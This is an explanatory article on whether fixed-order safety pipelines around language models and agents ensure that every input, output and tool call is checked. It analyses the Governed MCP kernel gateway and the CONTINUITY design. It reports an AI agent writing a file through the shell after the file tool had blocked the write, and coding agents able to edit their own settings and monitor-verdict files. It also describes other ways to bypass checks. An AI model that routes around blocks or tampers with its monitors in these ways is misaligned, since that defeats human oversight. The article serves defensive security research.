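# Can a fixed order of checks guarantee that no model input or output goes unchecked?

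## What the guarantee claims and what it rests on

A mediation pipeline is a chain of checks between an AI model and its users or tools. Companies that run language models use these pipelines to confirm who is asking, screen prompts for forbidden requests, and block answers that contain, for example, a customer's bank details. Many of these systems have a fixed enforcement order, meaning that their builders set the sequence of checks in advance and neither the user nor the model can change it. A fixed order ensures that nothing reaches or leaves the model unchecked only under conditions that the order itself does not supply, although sending every request through the same checks in the same sequence may seem to be enough.

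### One request and one tool call

Suppose an employee of an insurance company asks the firm's assistant to summarise a customer's complaint. The request goes first to a gateway, a separate service that forwards traffic to the model and can inspect it. The gateway confirms the employee's identity and attaches a correlation ID, an identifier included in every later log record about the request. An input check then passes or refuses the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model writes a summary, which goes through an output check. If the summary also passes, the gateway sends it to the employee and logs the exchange.

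Now the employee asks the assistant to email the summary to the customer. The language model can only produce text, so it writes a structured proposal that names a mail tool, a recipient and a message. The agent harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the tool calls it proposes, passes the proposal to the tool, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call external tools. The pipeline has to check the proposal before it reaches the mail server. It might check whether this employee's assistant may write to outside addresses, and whether the message contains another customer's data. The tool's reply then comes back to the model as new input, which needs its own check because it can contain text that a stranger wrote.

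Content crosses a boundary at four points: when the prompt goes to the model, when the answer goes to the user, when a call goes to the tool, and when the tool's result comes back. Each crossing is a release, and each kind of release has its own list of required checks. Governed MCP, the gateway in the next section, runs six of these checks.

### The claim, stated exactly

The guarantee that people want from such a pipeline comes to this: for every release there are earlier, completed, passing verdicts from each required check, in the prescribed order, on the same content that goes out. In symbols, for a release $r$ of content $c$ at time $t(r)$, with required checks $K_1,\dots,K_n$:

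$$\forall r\ \exists\, v_1,\dots,v_n:\quad v_i = K_i(c) = \text{pass for every } i,\qquad t(v_1)<\dots<t(v_n)<t(r)$$

Here $v_i$ is the verdict of check $K_i$, and $t(v_i)$ is the time when that check finishes. Fixed order accounts for the inequalities among the verdict times, but not for the quantifier at the front, which covers every release in the system, including those by routes the builders forgot.

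The guarantee also requires each check to be "completed", so it forbids a release when a check times out or crashes without a verdict. A system that refuses the request in that situation fails closed. If the system lets the request through instead, it fails open, and it guarantees only that each release followed either a pass or an outage. That gives little protection against anyone who can cause outages. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how two language-model monitors handle such failures, one in the coding agent Claude Code and one in its competitor Codex CLI. They fed each monitor five kinds of failure, including an empty reply and a dropped connection. All ten combinations blocked the action, but only after one to three minutes of retries.

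Several recent preprints prove or assert versions of the guarantee, each with a condition attached. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated finance, calls a deployment "gate-mediated" if tools can execute only through one specified procedure and every branch of that procedure writes to a ledger. In such a deployment, the ledger holds a completion record for a tool call exactly when the checks on authorization, boundary and policy all passed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy that runs each tool call through four policy layers in order, stops at the first denial, and forwards the call only if all four pass. It claims that every call goes through the proxy, which follows because its deployment model has no other path to the tools. The reasoning in both papers looks right. Whether a particular company's deployment meets the condition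 depends on its network, credentials and old code, so a proof about the gate can't establish it.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves that any run that breaks an enforced policy of this kind has a shortest initial part that already breaks it, and that this part ends in a step the safeguard was supposed to control. This helps investigators because each violation can be tied to a specific step. However, finding that step takes a record of the whole run, and in the paper's model the state of the world can change without leaving an entry in the recorded trace.

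### Where the idea comes from

The problem is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study's panel assumed that one of those people might be hostile and able to write programs. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for analysts to test completely.

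The monitor must always run. If a system suspends checking for some group of programs, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be just as tamper-proof and open to analysis as the monitor. His example was the GCOS III operating system on the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, which handled input and output for the user, ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not itself qualify as the monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Similarly, if an AI pipeline has an exempt service account or a leftover debugging route, whatever uses the exemption has to be as trustworthy as the filter it avoids.

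In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its current name, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and noted that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also advised skepticism about any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because that authority may have changed since.

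Another of their eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that designers should start from no access and specify the conditions that permit it. The argument is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas one that works by exclusion tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. Failing closed applies the same principle to a check that breaks down. Many content filters work by exclusion, which is one reason to expect their failures to go unnoticed.

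Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and Anderson left user authentication, physical security and communications outside the reference monitor. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) lists complete mediation among the principles that "have failed to thrive". Work on AI agents has since revived it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) sketches a framework in which a firewall intercepts every prompt an agent receives from outside and every response it sends out, on every access, not only the first.

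### The five premises behind the order

If a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them bypass the pipeline, perhaps through an old endpoint that nobody retired, then 1,000 requests a day go unchecked. Extra filters inside the pipeline do not reduce that number, however many there are.

To extend the invented figures, suppose that 1% of the requests on each route are harmful, and that each check inside the pipeline catches nine in ten harmful requests, independently of the others. Of the 10,000 harmful requests, 9,990 enter the pipeline and 10 do not. One check lets 999 through, two let about 100 through, and three let about 10 through. With three checks, the forgotten endpoint lets through about as many harmful requests as the whole pipeline, and further checks can reduce only the pipeline's share. These assumptions are optimistic, because real filters tend to miss the same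 things, and a person with bad intentions who finds the open route will prefer it.

This example fails on *coverage*, the share of real routes that cross the pipeline at all. Coverage is the first of five premises that the guarantee needs in addition to order, and each of the later cases tests one or more of them. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) states the coverage condition for agents: a claim that nothing can bypass the gate holds only if no path within the agent's reach produces the same effect without authorization. This is hard to ensure because different tools can produce the same effect. Li and colleagues found that the file tool of Gemini CLI, a third coding agent, blocked writes outside its assigned folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could still write there. When they let a real model do the task, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four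 of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The paper acknowledges that five runs are few, but one bypass is enough to refute a claim of full coverage.

Coverage is much harder to prove than to refute. *Who Holds the Pen?* reports 220 tests of direct access without a violation, and makes its guarantee conditional on the map of paths its audit drew up. Anderson had already described the limits of such evidence. If a "tiger team", a group hired to break into a system, finds nothing, he argued, the system's security is still unknown.

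A request can also take the right route and still go unexamined. *Execution of the check* means that the check examined the content, not just that it was called. The two can look the same from outside, because an empty function that returns "pass" produces the same log line as a careful inspection. Reusing a remembered verdict, which worried Saltzer and Schroeder, also fails this condition because the check does not run again.

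*Binding* is the requirement that the system delivers or carries out exactly what was checked. It fails when a later stage rewrites the text, or when the harness fills in part of a tool call after approval. *KNOX* (2026) addresses this with a signed statement whose hash, a short fingerprint of the data, covers the proposed action, the rules that applied to it and the verdict. If the action is altered afterwards, the hash no longer matches. In an ordinary pipeline, if the third check blacks out a phone number, the first two have passed a text that differs from the current one. Either they must run again, or the builders must show that the deletion could not have changed their verdicts.

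Many chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output check that finishes after the first sentence has appeared is too late to stop that sentence. The *hold* premise is that nothing goes out before the verdict on it is in, which is the last inequality in the formula. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor that runs on the host machine, observes every event in both directions, and can keep an action's effects in a staging area until it decides. The paper argues that a monitor that can only release or refuse must decide immediately, often without information about where an instruction came from or what the user intended, and so will either block legitimate work or release attacks. When the monitor refuses a held effect, it must notify the agent, or the agent will carry on as if the effect had happened. Every operation with an outside effect must also wait for release.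 *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves properties of its gate's verdicts outright, but its wider guarantee depends on this condition.

The last premise is *tamper resistance*, which means that those subject to the check cannot change it or turn it off. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings files in the most permissive mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in a stricter mode. The experiment did not establish whether the programs then adopted the changes. In Codex CLI, the agent can also write to the file that holds the monitor's verdict. This monitor failed closed in every trial, so a check can fail closed and still be open to tampering by the agent it checks.

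### A skipped check and a wrong verdict

All five premises can hold even when the checks are poor. A filter may run on the right text, in time and without interference, and still pass something it should have refused. Such a wrong verdict is a different failure from a skipped check. Engineers can look for skipped checks by comparing releases with verdicts, but finding wrong verdicts requires knowing the right answers. The remedies also differ, since a better classifier does not help with traffic that never reaches it.

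In tests by Li and colleagues, 15 harmless actions reached the monitor in Claude Code. It approved 14 and refused one, on a test file, as "irreversible local destruction", so the check ran but its judgement was mistaken. *KNOX* also separates whether a check ran from whether its judgement was correct. Its signed statements let an outsider conclude that a particular judge returned a particular label on a particular action, but whether the label is correct remains an empirical question about the judge.

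Using a language model as a check affects what anyone can prove. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts whose failure can break its security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in this base. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places language models and classifiers outside the base, so the paper claims deterministic enforcement only for mediation and for what follows from a classifier's output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that provable defences may be impossible when the trusted base includes a language model, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and nobody can prove that the model will enforce a policy every time.

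These positions are compatible as long as the guarantee is only that a classifier examines every message. That guarantee can hold even if the classifier misses one harmful prompt in ten.

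## A gateway that runs six checks in fixed order

Anima OS is an experimental operating system for AI agents. Its kernel, the part of an operating system with full control of the machine, puts every MCP tool call through six layers of checks in the same order. Son (2026) describes and tests this gateway in *Governed MCP*. Son, an independent researcher, built the system and decided which test cases counted as dangerous, so every figure for the gateway is his own. In July 2026 he revised the paper, withdrawing or correcting several numbers and the claim that the gateway covered every path.

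The gateway checks only one of the four crossings in the insurance example, the call from the model to the tool. Prompts and the model's answers to the user do not pass through it. Son plans to add a check on tool results, and he calls malicious instructions in them the strongest class of attack still open.

### The six layers

An agent in Anima OS is a program in WebAssembly (WASM), a compact format for programs that run inside a sandbox. The agent reaches the rest of the system through a short list of functions that the sandbox provides, and a tool call goes through one of these to the gateway.

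The first layer, schema validation, checks the call against the tool's declared input format. It rejects a call that names an unknown tool, leaves out a required field or contains text where a number is required. The check takes 0.10 microseconds on average.

The second layer checks trust. Anima OS sorts agents into four tiers by their origin, signature and record so far, and each tool has a minimum tier for access. A program of unknown origin can't use the shell tool, whatever the command. This check takes 1.15 microseconds. The third layer limits how often each agent can use each tool, and takes 0.02 microseconds. Son's examples are ten web fetches or one shell command per second.

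The fourth layer, the pre-filter, searches the call's arguments for phrases known from earlier attacks and for suspicious encoded text. It takes 7.50 microseconds, the longest of the layers that need little compute. In a separate test, it caught about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts on its own.

The fifth layer, ProbeLogits, is the only one that interprets what a call means. It prompts a language model of about seven billion parameters to judge whether the proposed action is dangerous. The gateway reads the judgment from the scores (logits) that the model gives to two possible next words, one meaning safe and the other dangerous, without generating text. This takes about 358 milliseconds with the model Qwen2.5-7B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that generates its verdict as text, took between 851 and 1,142 milliseconds on the same hardware. Because the gateway uses the same loaded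 model as the agent, it saves the model's working memory before the check and restores it afterwards, so that the safety question doesn't become part of the agent's conversation.

The sixth layer takes 1.83 microseconds to apply twelve fixed rules, which Son calls constitutional principles. One rule forbids shell commands that touch the file of stored passwords, and another stops agents in the lowest tier from posting data to private network addresses. After the decision, the gateway takes another 0.73 microseconds to add an entry to a log in which each record contains a hash of the previous one.

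Together, the log and the five layers that use no model take 11.3 microseconds, averaged over 64 harmless calls. The model-based layer takes 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. Son measured that time with conventional inference software outside Anima OS. Inside Anima OS, the same kind of check took 2,596.6 milliseconds on average, because the system reads the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two measurements used different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable, but anyone running Anima OS should expect a time closer to the second. The first version of the paper gave 65 milliseconds, which was the time for a single token.

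Son's released code also differs slightly from the six layers he describes. It adds a check for a system-wide lockdown before the first layer and a check for a kill switch between the trust check and the rate limit. The pre-filter runs inside the ProbeLogits module, immediately before the model. The order is still fixed, but an auditor who relied only on the diagram would have the wrong list of stages.

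### Why the cheap checks come first

If any layer refuses a call, the run ends and the later layers never check it. They could not reverse the refusal anyway, since a call must pass all six layers to go ahead. Stopping early doesn't weaken the guarantee, which covers only calls that go ahead. The log records which layer refused the call, but not what the later layers would have decided.

Early stopping is what makes the order matter for cost. Suppose check $i$ costs $c_i$ and passes a share $p_i$ of the calls that reach it. If the checks are independent, the expected cost of a call is

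$$E = c_1 + p_1c_2 + p_1p_2c_3 + \dots$$

Each check runs only on calls that passed every earlier check, so the order affects the total cost. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) prove in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* that sorting the checks by ascending $c_i/(1-p_i)$ minimizes this total, where $c_i$ is a check's cost and $p_i$ is the share of calls it passes. Their proof swaps two neighbouring checks, A and B. Running A first costs $c_A + p_Ac_B$, and running B first costs $c_B + p_Bc_A$. The first sum is no larger than the second exactly when $c_A/(1-p_A) \le c_B/(1-p_B)$. Any other order contains a pair of neighbours that breaks this condition, and swapping them lowers the total cost. The rule predates this paper, and *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, lists it as an established result for tests that must all pass.

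Running the checks that take the least work first only approximates the best order. If one check takes 1 unit of work and refuses 1% of calls, and another takes 2 units and refuses half of them, running the 1-unit check first takes an average of 2.98 units per call, while running it second takes 2.50. In 500 simulated runs with 50 filters each, Paranjape and colleagues found that sorting by work alone was consistently worse than the optimal order.

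The layers in Governed MCP differ so much in running time that the approximation is nearly always good enough. Running the pre-filter before the model-based layer saves time if the pre-filter refuses at least one call in about 48,000, even if the model-based layer would refuse every call it saw. By the same arithmetic, the sixth layer is in the wrong place. Its rules take under two microseconds, so they should run before the model if they refuse at least one call in about 196,000. Son relies on these rules as a defence when the model is confidently wrong, but they would work equally well for that if they ran before the model.

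The order of independent checks doesn't affect which calls get through, because a call has to pass all of them. Order matters mainly for checks that depend on one another or on earlier calls. Schema validation should come first because the other checks read the fields it has confirmed, and the rate limit has to come before the model to protect it from a flood of calls. Even then, the limit may not protect the model very well. At 358 milliseconds per call, the gateway can process about 2.8 calls per second, so a single agent making ten web fetches per second, as in Son's example, would overload it.

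Lightweight checks can also save compute, but using them this way can change the guarantee. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight probe monitors the model's output continuously, and a small classifier that needs more compute examines an exchange only when the probe's confidence score calls for it. In the paper's own data, the two together outperformed the small classifier used alone, with about a hundredth of the compute. But because the probe can now clear an exchange as well as stop it, the classifier no longer examines every exchange. The builders can still guarantee that the probe checks every exchange.

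Son would like to add a small model of this kind ahead of the large one, but his tests were discouraging. A model with 135 million parameters blocked only about 13% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, while one with 500 million wrongly refused about 70% of safe prompts. He concludes that a small first-stage model would have to learn from the large one's judgements.

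### Why the checks are in the kernel

Son put the gateway in the kernel because a safety library inside the agent's own process has no more privilege than the agent, so the agent's code can skip it, replace it or change its verdict.

On the type of processor that Anima OS uses, the kernel runs at a privilege level called "ring 0" and ordinary programs run in "ring 3", where the hardware prevents them from writing to the kernel's memory. The gateway runs in ring 0. An agent in the WASM sandbox can't address the gateway's memory and can enter the kernel only through the functions that the kernel offers. This directly supports the premise of tamper resistance and is the strongest part of the paper's case.

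Other designs address the same problem. *Grimlock* (2026), a guard for communication between agents, rejects enforcement in libraries as easy to bypass, since an agent may start new processes and open its own network connections. *Agenra* (2026) runs its checks in a core whose functions have machine-checked proofs, but the barrier around that core is a Python language feature within a single process, which the paper concedes does not isolate arbitrary Python code. The proofs therefore help only while the agent can't run its own code in that process.

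That condition also limits Son's objection to libraries. His threat model treats the agent as the attacker and assumes it controls the code around the check. The assistant in the insurance example doesn't control that code, because its model only writes proposals and the harness decides what to do with them. The model can't reach a library in that harness unless a tool or a bug lets it run code there. The objection is much stronger for coding agents, whose main job is to run code.

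Where a separate privilege level is necessary, it can be added to an existing operating system. *Grimlock* and *ActPlane* (2026) both use eBPF, which loads small programs into an existing kernel. In *ActPlane*, a privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts, and enforcement then extends to any processes the agent launches. *Kairos* argues for watching the whole isolation boundary because a monitor limited to a declared set of tools can't control what happens inside a script that the agent writes and runs. Son himself recommends a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to anyone facing an attacker who knows how to exploit flaws in the sandbox. The gateway could then run inside the isolated machine.

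Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that its Agent Governance Toolkit, one of the libraries Son criticises, allows every action by default if a developer installs it but forgets to load any policies. The dashboard still shows "governed" status. A kernel gateway with an empty rule set would fail in the same way, despite its privilege. Microsoft presents the toolkit as application-layer middleware and advises customers to put containers and network restrictions underneath it, so the company and Son agree about what a library can't do.

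The kernel also makes Anderson's third requirement, that analysts can verify the whole mechanism, hard to meet. The Anima OS kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust. Since a line of Rust usually becomes several instructions, the kernel is probably larger than GCOS III, which Anderson thought too big to analyse. Son calls the gateway verifiable because each protected interface has one entry point and his test suite exercises these entry points. That makes the gateway easier to audit, but it falls well short of Anderson's requirement, since a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could disable the checks.

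### From 123 paths to 59

In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that he had tested 123 paths from agents to the system and that all of them went through the gateway. He has since withdrawn this claim. The 123 paths were variations on only 15 functions, differing in the type of input or in how an error arose. A program generated the list from the definition of the sandbox's interface. This method can find an unguarded branch within the interface, but not a route outside it.

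For the revision, Son rebuilt the test and counted 59 paths of three kinds. They include system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | No verdict needed | Ungated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Functions that the sandbox offers | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls from ring 3 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

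The 43 mediated paths include one system call that has its own check. Of the ten that need no verdict, three are sandbox functions that only read, two are system calls that read descriptive information, and five are system calls that access no resource. Leaving out the read-only functions is a judgement about what they can reveal, since reading confidential data may itself be harmful.

The remaining six system calls reach real resources without passing the gateway. They store and fetch data and carry messages between programs, and Son has scheduled a fix for a later milestone. Son says an agent in the WASM sandbox can't make system calls itself, so the gap concerns code that runs as an ordinary program. The gateway still mediates only 43 of the 49 paths that need a verdict, or 88%, and that percentage doesn't measure how much traffic uses the other six.

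The new count is more credible than the old one, partly because it includes failures, but Son ran it during a single boot of the machine. For the 20 MCP tools, he used dry runs, in which the gateway returns a verdict but the action isn't carried out. The list of paths also came from the system's builder. Comparing that list with an independent record of what reached the outside world, such as one kept by a kernel, would be a stronger test of coverage.

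### Seven dangerous calls that passed every layer

Son tested the gateway's judgement on 101 tool calls, 37 of which he had labelled dangerous and 64 harmless. The full pipeline refused 30 of the dangerous calls and 9 of the harmless ones. He summarises this with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of refused calls that were dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous calls that the gateway refused). With $TP$ for dangerous calls refused, $FP$ for harmless calls refused and $FN$ for dangerous calls allowed,

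$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{60}{60+9+7} \approx 0.789$$

All six checks ran in order on the seven dangerous calls that got through, so the failures were wrong verdicts rather than skipped checks. In one miss that Son describes, a short command renamed all the files in a website's folder to hide them, and the model classified this as harmless renaming. Tuning may not help much. A higher setting makes the model-based check refuse more readily, but raising it from 0.70 to 1.00 left all four counts unchanged.

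When Son removed the model-based layer, the score fell to 0.357. If there were still nine false alarms, the remaining layers caught only 10 of the 37 dangerous calls. On this benchmark, most of the protection therefore comes from the model-based layer, the only one whose correctness nobody can prove. The rules can detect a forbidden tool or a familiar phrase, but a command to overwrite the boot disk with zeros contains no known attack phrase, and it was the model that classified it as destructive.

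Removing the pre-filter raised the score slightly, to 0.805. When every refusal is final, removing a check can only let more calls through, so the score could improve only if the pre-filter had been refusing harmless calls. But with 37 dangerous and 64 harmless calls, the score rounds to 0.805 only if the gateway caught at least 31 dangerous ones, one more than it caught with the pre-filter. Something else must have changed between the two runs, perhaps the model's answers or the module that the pre-filter and the model share.

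A difference of one call is too small to show that the pre-filter does harm. Son gave the first version's score of 0.773 a 95% confidence interval from 0.656 to 0.870, far wider than the difference between 0.789 and 0.805. The test does suggest that the pre-filter's value is in saving time. The separate contribution of the twelve rules is unknown because the code has no switch that turns off only those rules.

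The model-based check does much better on public benchmarks than in Son's own test, where it blocked 81% of the dangerous calls. With three different models, it blocked 98% to 99% of the HarmBench requests that did not concern copyright. HarmBench tests the check by itself, on obviously harmful requests. Tool calls may well be harder to judge, because the danger of a command often depends on where it runs.

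### Two branches of the printed algorithm

Two branches of the paper's gateway algorithm complicate the general description. In the first, a call can pass the model's check even if the model classifies it as dangerous. The gateway refuses such a call only when the model's confidence is above 0.90. If the confidence is above 0.70 but no higher than 0.90, the gateway logs a warning and lets the call continue to the twelve rules, and the call goes ahead unless one of them forbids it. At 0.70 or below, the call continues without a warning.

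A threshold is useful because refusing every doubtful call would make the agent hard to use. But a person who reads that every call "passed the safety check" probably won't realize that the model rated some of them dangerous with 85% confidence. The guarantee holds for those calls only because the builder defined a pass to include them. An operator can count the warnings to find out how often this happens.

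The second branch handles a model that is unavailable. The algorithm refuses the call, so the gateway fails closed, as Son claims. Every other refusal in the algorithm includes an instruction to add an entry to the audit log. This one doesn't, although according to the text a record follows every decision. The omission may be only a mistake in the printed algorithm. If the working code also omits the entry, an outage would block agents without leaving any refusals in the log, and an investigator could mistake a broken check for a period of low activity. A tester could find out by making the model unavailable and looking for the entry.

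Failing closed also helps only when the model gives no answer. If the model returns a well-formed but wrong score, the gateway treats it as a verdict. Son relies on a calibration test at machine startup and the twelve rules to limit the damage.

### What Son says the argument does not prove

Son claims complete mediation only for ordinary calls from the sandbox into the system, where the agent waits for the reply. The claim does not cover kernel flaws, hardware tampering, or information leaked through the timing of operations. It assumes that an error inside the sandbox returns control without side effects, and that the system rejects any program that requests a function outside the registered list. It also depends on Cranelift, the compiler that translates WASM programs into machine code and keeps them inside the sandbox. Researchers have found flaws in Cranelift before, and a new one could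 let an agent bypass the gateway.

Son's threat model leaves out several other problems. The one most relevant to the guarantee concerns binding, the link between a name and what it refers to. The gateway checks the text of a call, such as a file name, and the tool looks up that name later. If the name comes to refer to a different file in between, the tool acts on a file the gateway never checked. According to Son, this can't happen while an agent does one thing at a time, but it can when several operations run at once. A tool that acted only on a copy fixed at the time of the check would close the gap. The gateway also doesn't inspect data that agents exchange through shared memory.

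Tamper resistance also has an exception, because Anima OS loads the language model that acts as judge from a file on a disk or USB drive without checking a signature. Anyone who can replace that file can replace the judge. Son intends to add signed models. He has not yet connected the gateway to outside MCP servers over the web, where a company would most want it, or let outside attackers try to get past it.

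## Stages that demand proof that the previous stage ran

The six layers of Governed MCP run in order because one piece of code calls them in turn. Developers can also write the order into a list that a framework reads, or make each stage require proof that the previous one ran.

A sequence of calls in code is easy to read and test, and it works for every request that enters at the top. It fails when someone adds another entry point. Suppose a programmer writes a retry function that shortens a failed tool call and resends it straight to the tool. The shortened call skips every check that the original went through, and nothing in a call that reaches the tool shows whether it was checked.

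### Orders kept in a list

A list lets developers change the order without rewriting the program. LangChain, a framework for building agents, uses a list of "middleware", components that run before, after or around each model call. Their steps before the call run in list order, and their steps after it run in reverse. So if the list puts a redactor before a policy check, LangChain redacts prompts before checking them but checks answers before redacting them.

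A component that wraps the model call can also skip the call, which is useful for caching. But if the cache also wraps a safety check, it can return a stored answer without running the check. Components can also end a run early by jumping past later stages. LangChain advises developers to put critical components first.

Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, has a similar list of checks on changes to the system. Its *Dynamic Admission Control* documents several settings that can let a change skip a check. An operator can restrict a check to objects with certain labels, but users who set their own labels may be able to avoid it. A check that matches only one version of an interface misses the same change made through another version. A fail-open setting lets a change through when a check crashes or times out. Kubernetes avoids the last two problems by default, because it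 matches equivalent versions and rejects the request if a check crashes or times out.

Software can catch some faulty lists of checks before using them. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a simulator for attacks on AI agents that operate control rooms, has ten optional guardrails in a fixed order. It won't start if someone enables a guardrail but not another one it depends on. But even a correct list gives a later stage no proof that an earlier one ran on a particular request.

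### When a stage rewrites what an earlier one checked

Suppose the insurance company's assistant may send email only to approved partners, and it proposes a message to "repair-partner". The policy check approves that name. A later lookup stage replaces the name with an email address from the directory. If the directory entry is wrong, the message goes to a stranger, even though both stages ran in the prescribed order. If the lookup had run first, the policy check would have blocked the message to the stranger's address.

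Redaction has a similar problem. A check that refuses any message with a policy number will block the message if it runs before redaction but let it through if it runs after. Redacting last can also change the meaning of an approved text. A redactor that deletes the whole sentence around a policy number might delete the condition attached to an offer, and the customer would receive a promise that no check had approved.

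Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Kubernetes narrows it by running all the rewriting stages before the validating stages. The rewriting stages can still interfere with one another, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, no single order works in all cases. For example, one stage may add a component to a program after another has adjusted all the existing components. Kubernetes can rerun the earlier stage, but it doesn't guarantee another run if the rerun causes further changes. It therefore recommends a validating stage for any check that must examine the final version.

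A check can also become outdated if the outside world changes before the agent acts. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies agents that check something with one tool and then act on it with another. One of its remedies is to fuse the two tools into a single operation, so that nothing can change in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that combining this remedy with prompt rewriting and state monitoring reduced the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

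### Guarantees passed from stage to stage

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) requires evidence for each change between stages. Zheng and Yang, the founders of ZAST.AI, built and tested the system themselves. In their example, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant's alias. An adapter, the component that translates the request for the payment service, then replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account. The adapter's signature proves only that the adapter produced this version, and a permit issued afterwards would match the attacker's payment exactly.

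CONTINUITY has three stages, each with a contract that names the guarantees it requires and the one it adds:

| Stage | Guarantees it requires | Guarantee it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The task's authority, the sources of its data and the model's context are authenticated | The context survived the memory stage intact |
| Gateway | The context survived the memory stage intact | Current policy authorizes the action |
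| Adapter | Current policy authorizes the action | The action is in its final form, with a real address |

The request travels in a signed envelope that contains the proposed action, its security context, the identity of the stage that produced it and a sequence number. The security context records who asked, for which task, with what authority and under which policy. The first envelope must come from a trusted entry point, and a separate authority must sign a grant that limits the whole task. Without this grant, the first envelope could list excessive authority.

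Each stage produces a new envelope and a signed receipt. The receipt contains hashes of the envelopes before and after the stage, and a list of the fields that changed. A verifier recomputes the changes, so it catches any that are missing from the list. The operator decides in advance which key may sign for which stage.

Some fields may only become more restrictive. An ordinary stage can't add authority, widen the agent's power to delegate, make untrusted data look more trustworthy or return to an older policy. Only a separately verified grant can add authority. Because this holds at every stage, no series of summaries, memory updates or translations can give an action authority that the grants didn't contain.

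The adapter still has to change the address. CONTINUITY allows this if a trusted directory has signed a statement linking the alias to the new address for this task and stage. A compromised adapter can't forge that statement, but if the directory is wrong, the verifier will accept the wrong address.

Before the pipeline runs, a static linter inspects the configuration to check that the initial grant or an earlier stage supplies every field and guarantee a stage needs. It can catch a gateway placed before the memory stage, but not an invalid signature or a changed value. The runtime verifier therefore makes the final decision.

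In the prototype, one verifier examines the whole chain after the adapter has finished. It goes through the stages in order and accepts a stage's guarantee only if all the checks on that stage succeed. If the memory stage is missing, the gateway's requirement fails and the verifier rejects the action. The later stages may already have run by then, but nothing has gone out.

An approved action receives a single-use permit. The component that carries out the action, called the finality sink, checks the permit again just before acting. It confirms the caller, the exact action and the current policy, and checks that nobody has revoked the grant or already used the permit. This leaves almost no gap between check and use in the prototype, which keeps its records in memory and updates them in one step. A real payment provider must handle simultaneous requests and partial failures, which Zheng and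 Yang leave to future adapters.

Other recent systems bind approvals to exact actions. *CAVA* (2026) puts an action into a standard form and then attaches the approval to a fingerprint of that form, so the approval doesn't depend on how the command is written. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that requires permission for a call's protected fields, its exact effect and the call itself, all tied to the same description of the action. Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized calls in 400 coding episodes, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely.

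### What the CONTINUITY tests covered

Zheng and Yang designed 32 types of fault, such as a substituted address or a reused permit. They created 20 variations of each fault in each of four domains (office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), for a total of 2,560 attacks. They added 700 legitimate tasks and 200 ambiguous ones, in which an outside source had supplied a value that nobody had validated.

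The full system prevented all 2,560 harmful effects, completed every legitimate task and referred every ambiguous task for a further decision. The best of six weaker designs combined a gateway policy with a permit bound to the final action, and it allowed harm in 65.6% of attacks. Both of its controls worked, but nothing linked the action the gateway had approved to the action on the permit.

Zheng and Yang then disabled one check at a time and ran one example of each of the 128 combinations of fault and domain. Attacks succeeded again in 24 combinations without the checks on where values came from, 24 without the contract checks, 16 without authentication of the initial grant, and eight without the directory's statements. Removing the rule against added authority let no attacks through, because other checks caught the same faults. Zheng and Yang warn that this doesn't make the rule unnecessary.

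The test shows that the code enforces the rules its designers wrote for it. It is weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, since the same people designed the faults and the defences, and the variations are not independent samples. The test used no language model, because it assumed an attacker already controlled the model's proposals. Verification took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, excluding network delay.

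The 32 faults also don't include an omitted stage, the most obvious way for a fixed order to fail. The verifier should catch an omission because it rejects chains of the wrong length and gaps in the sequence numbers, but the perfect score doesn't directly measure whether it does.

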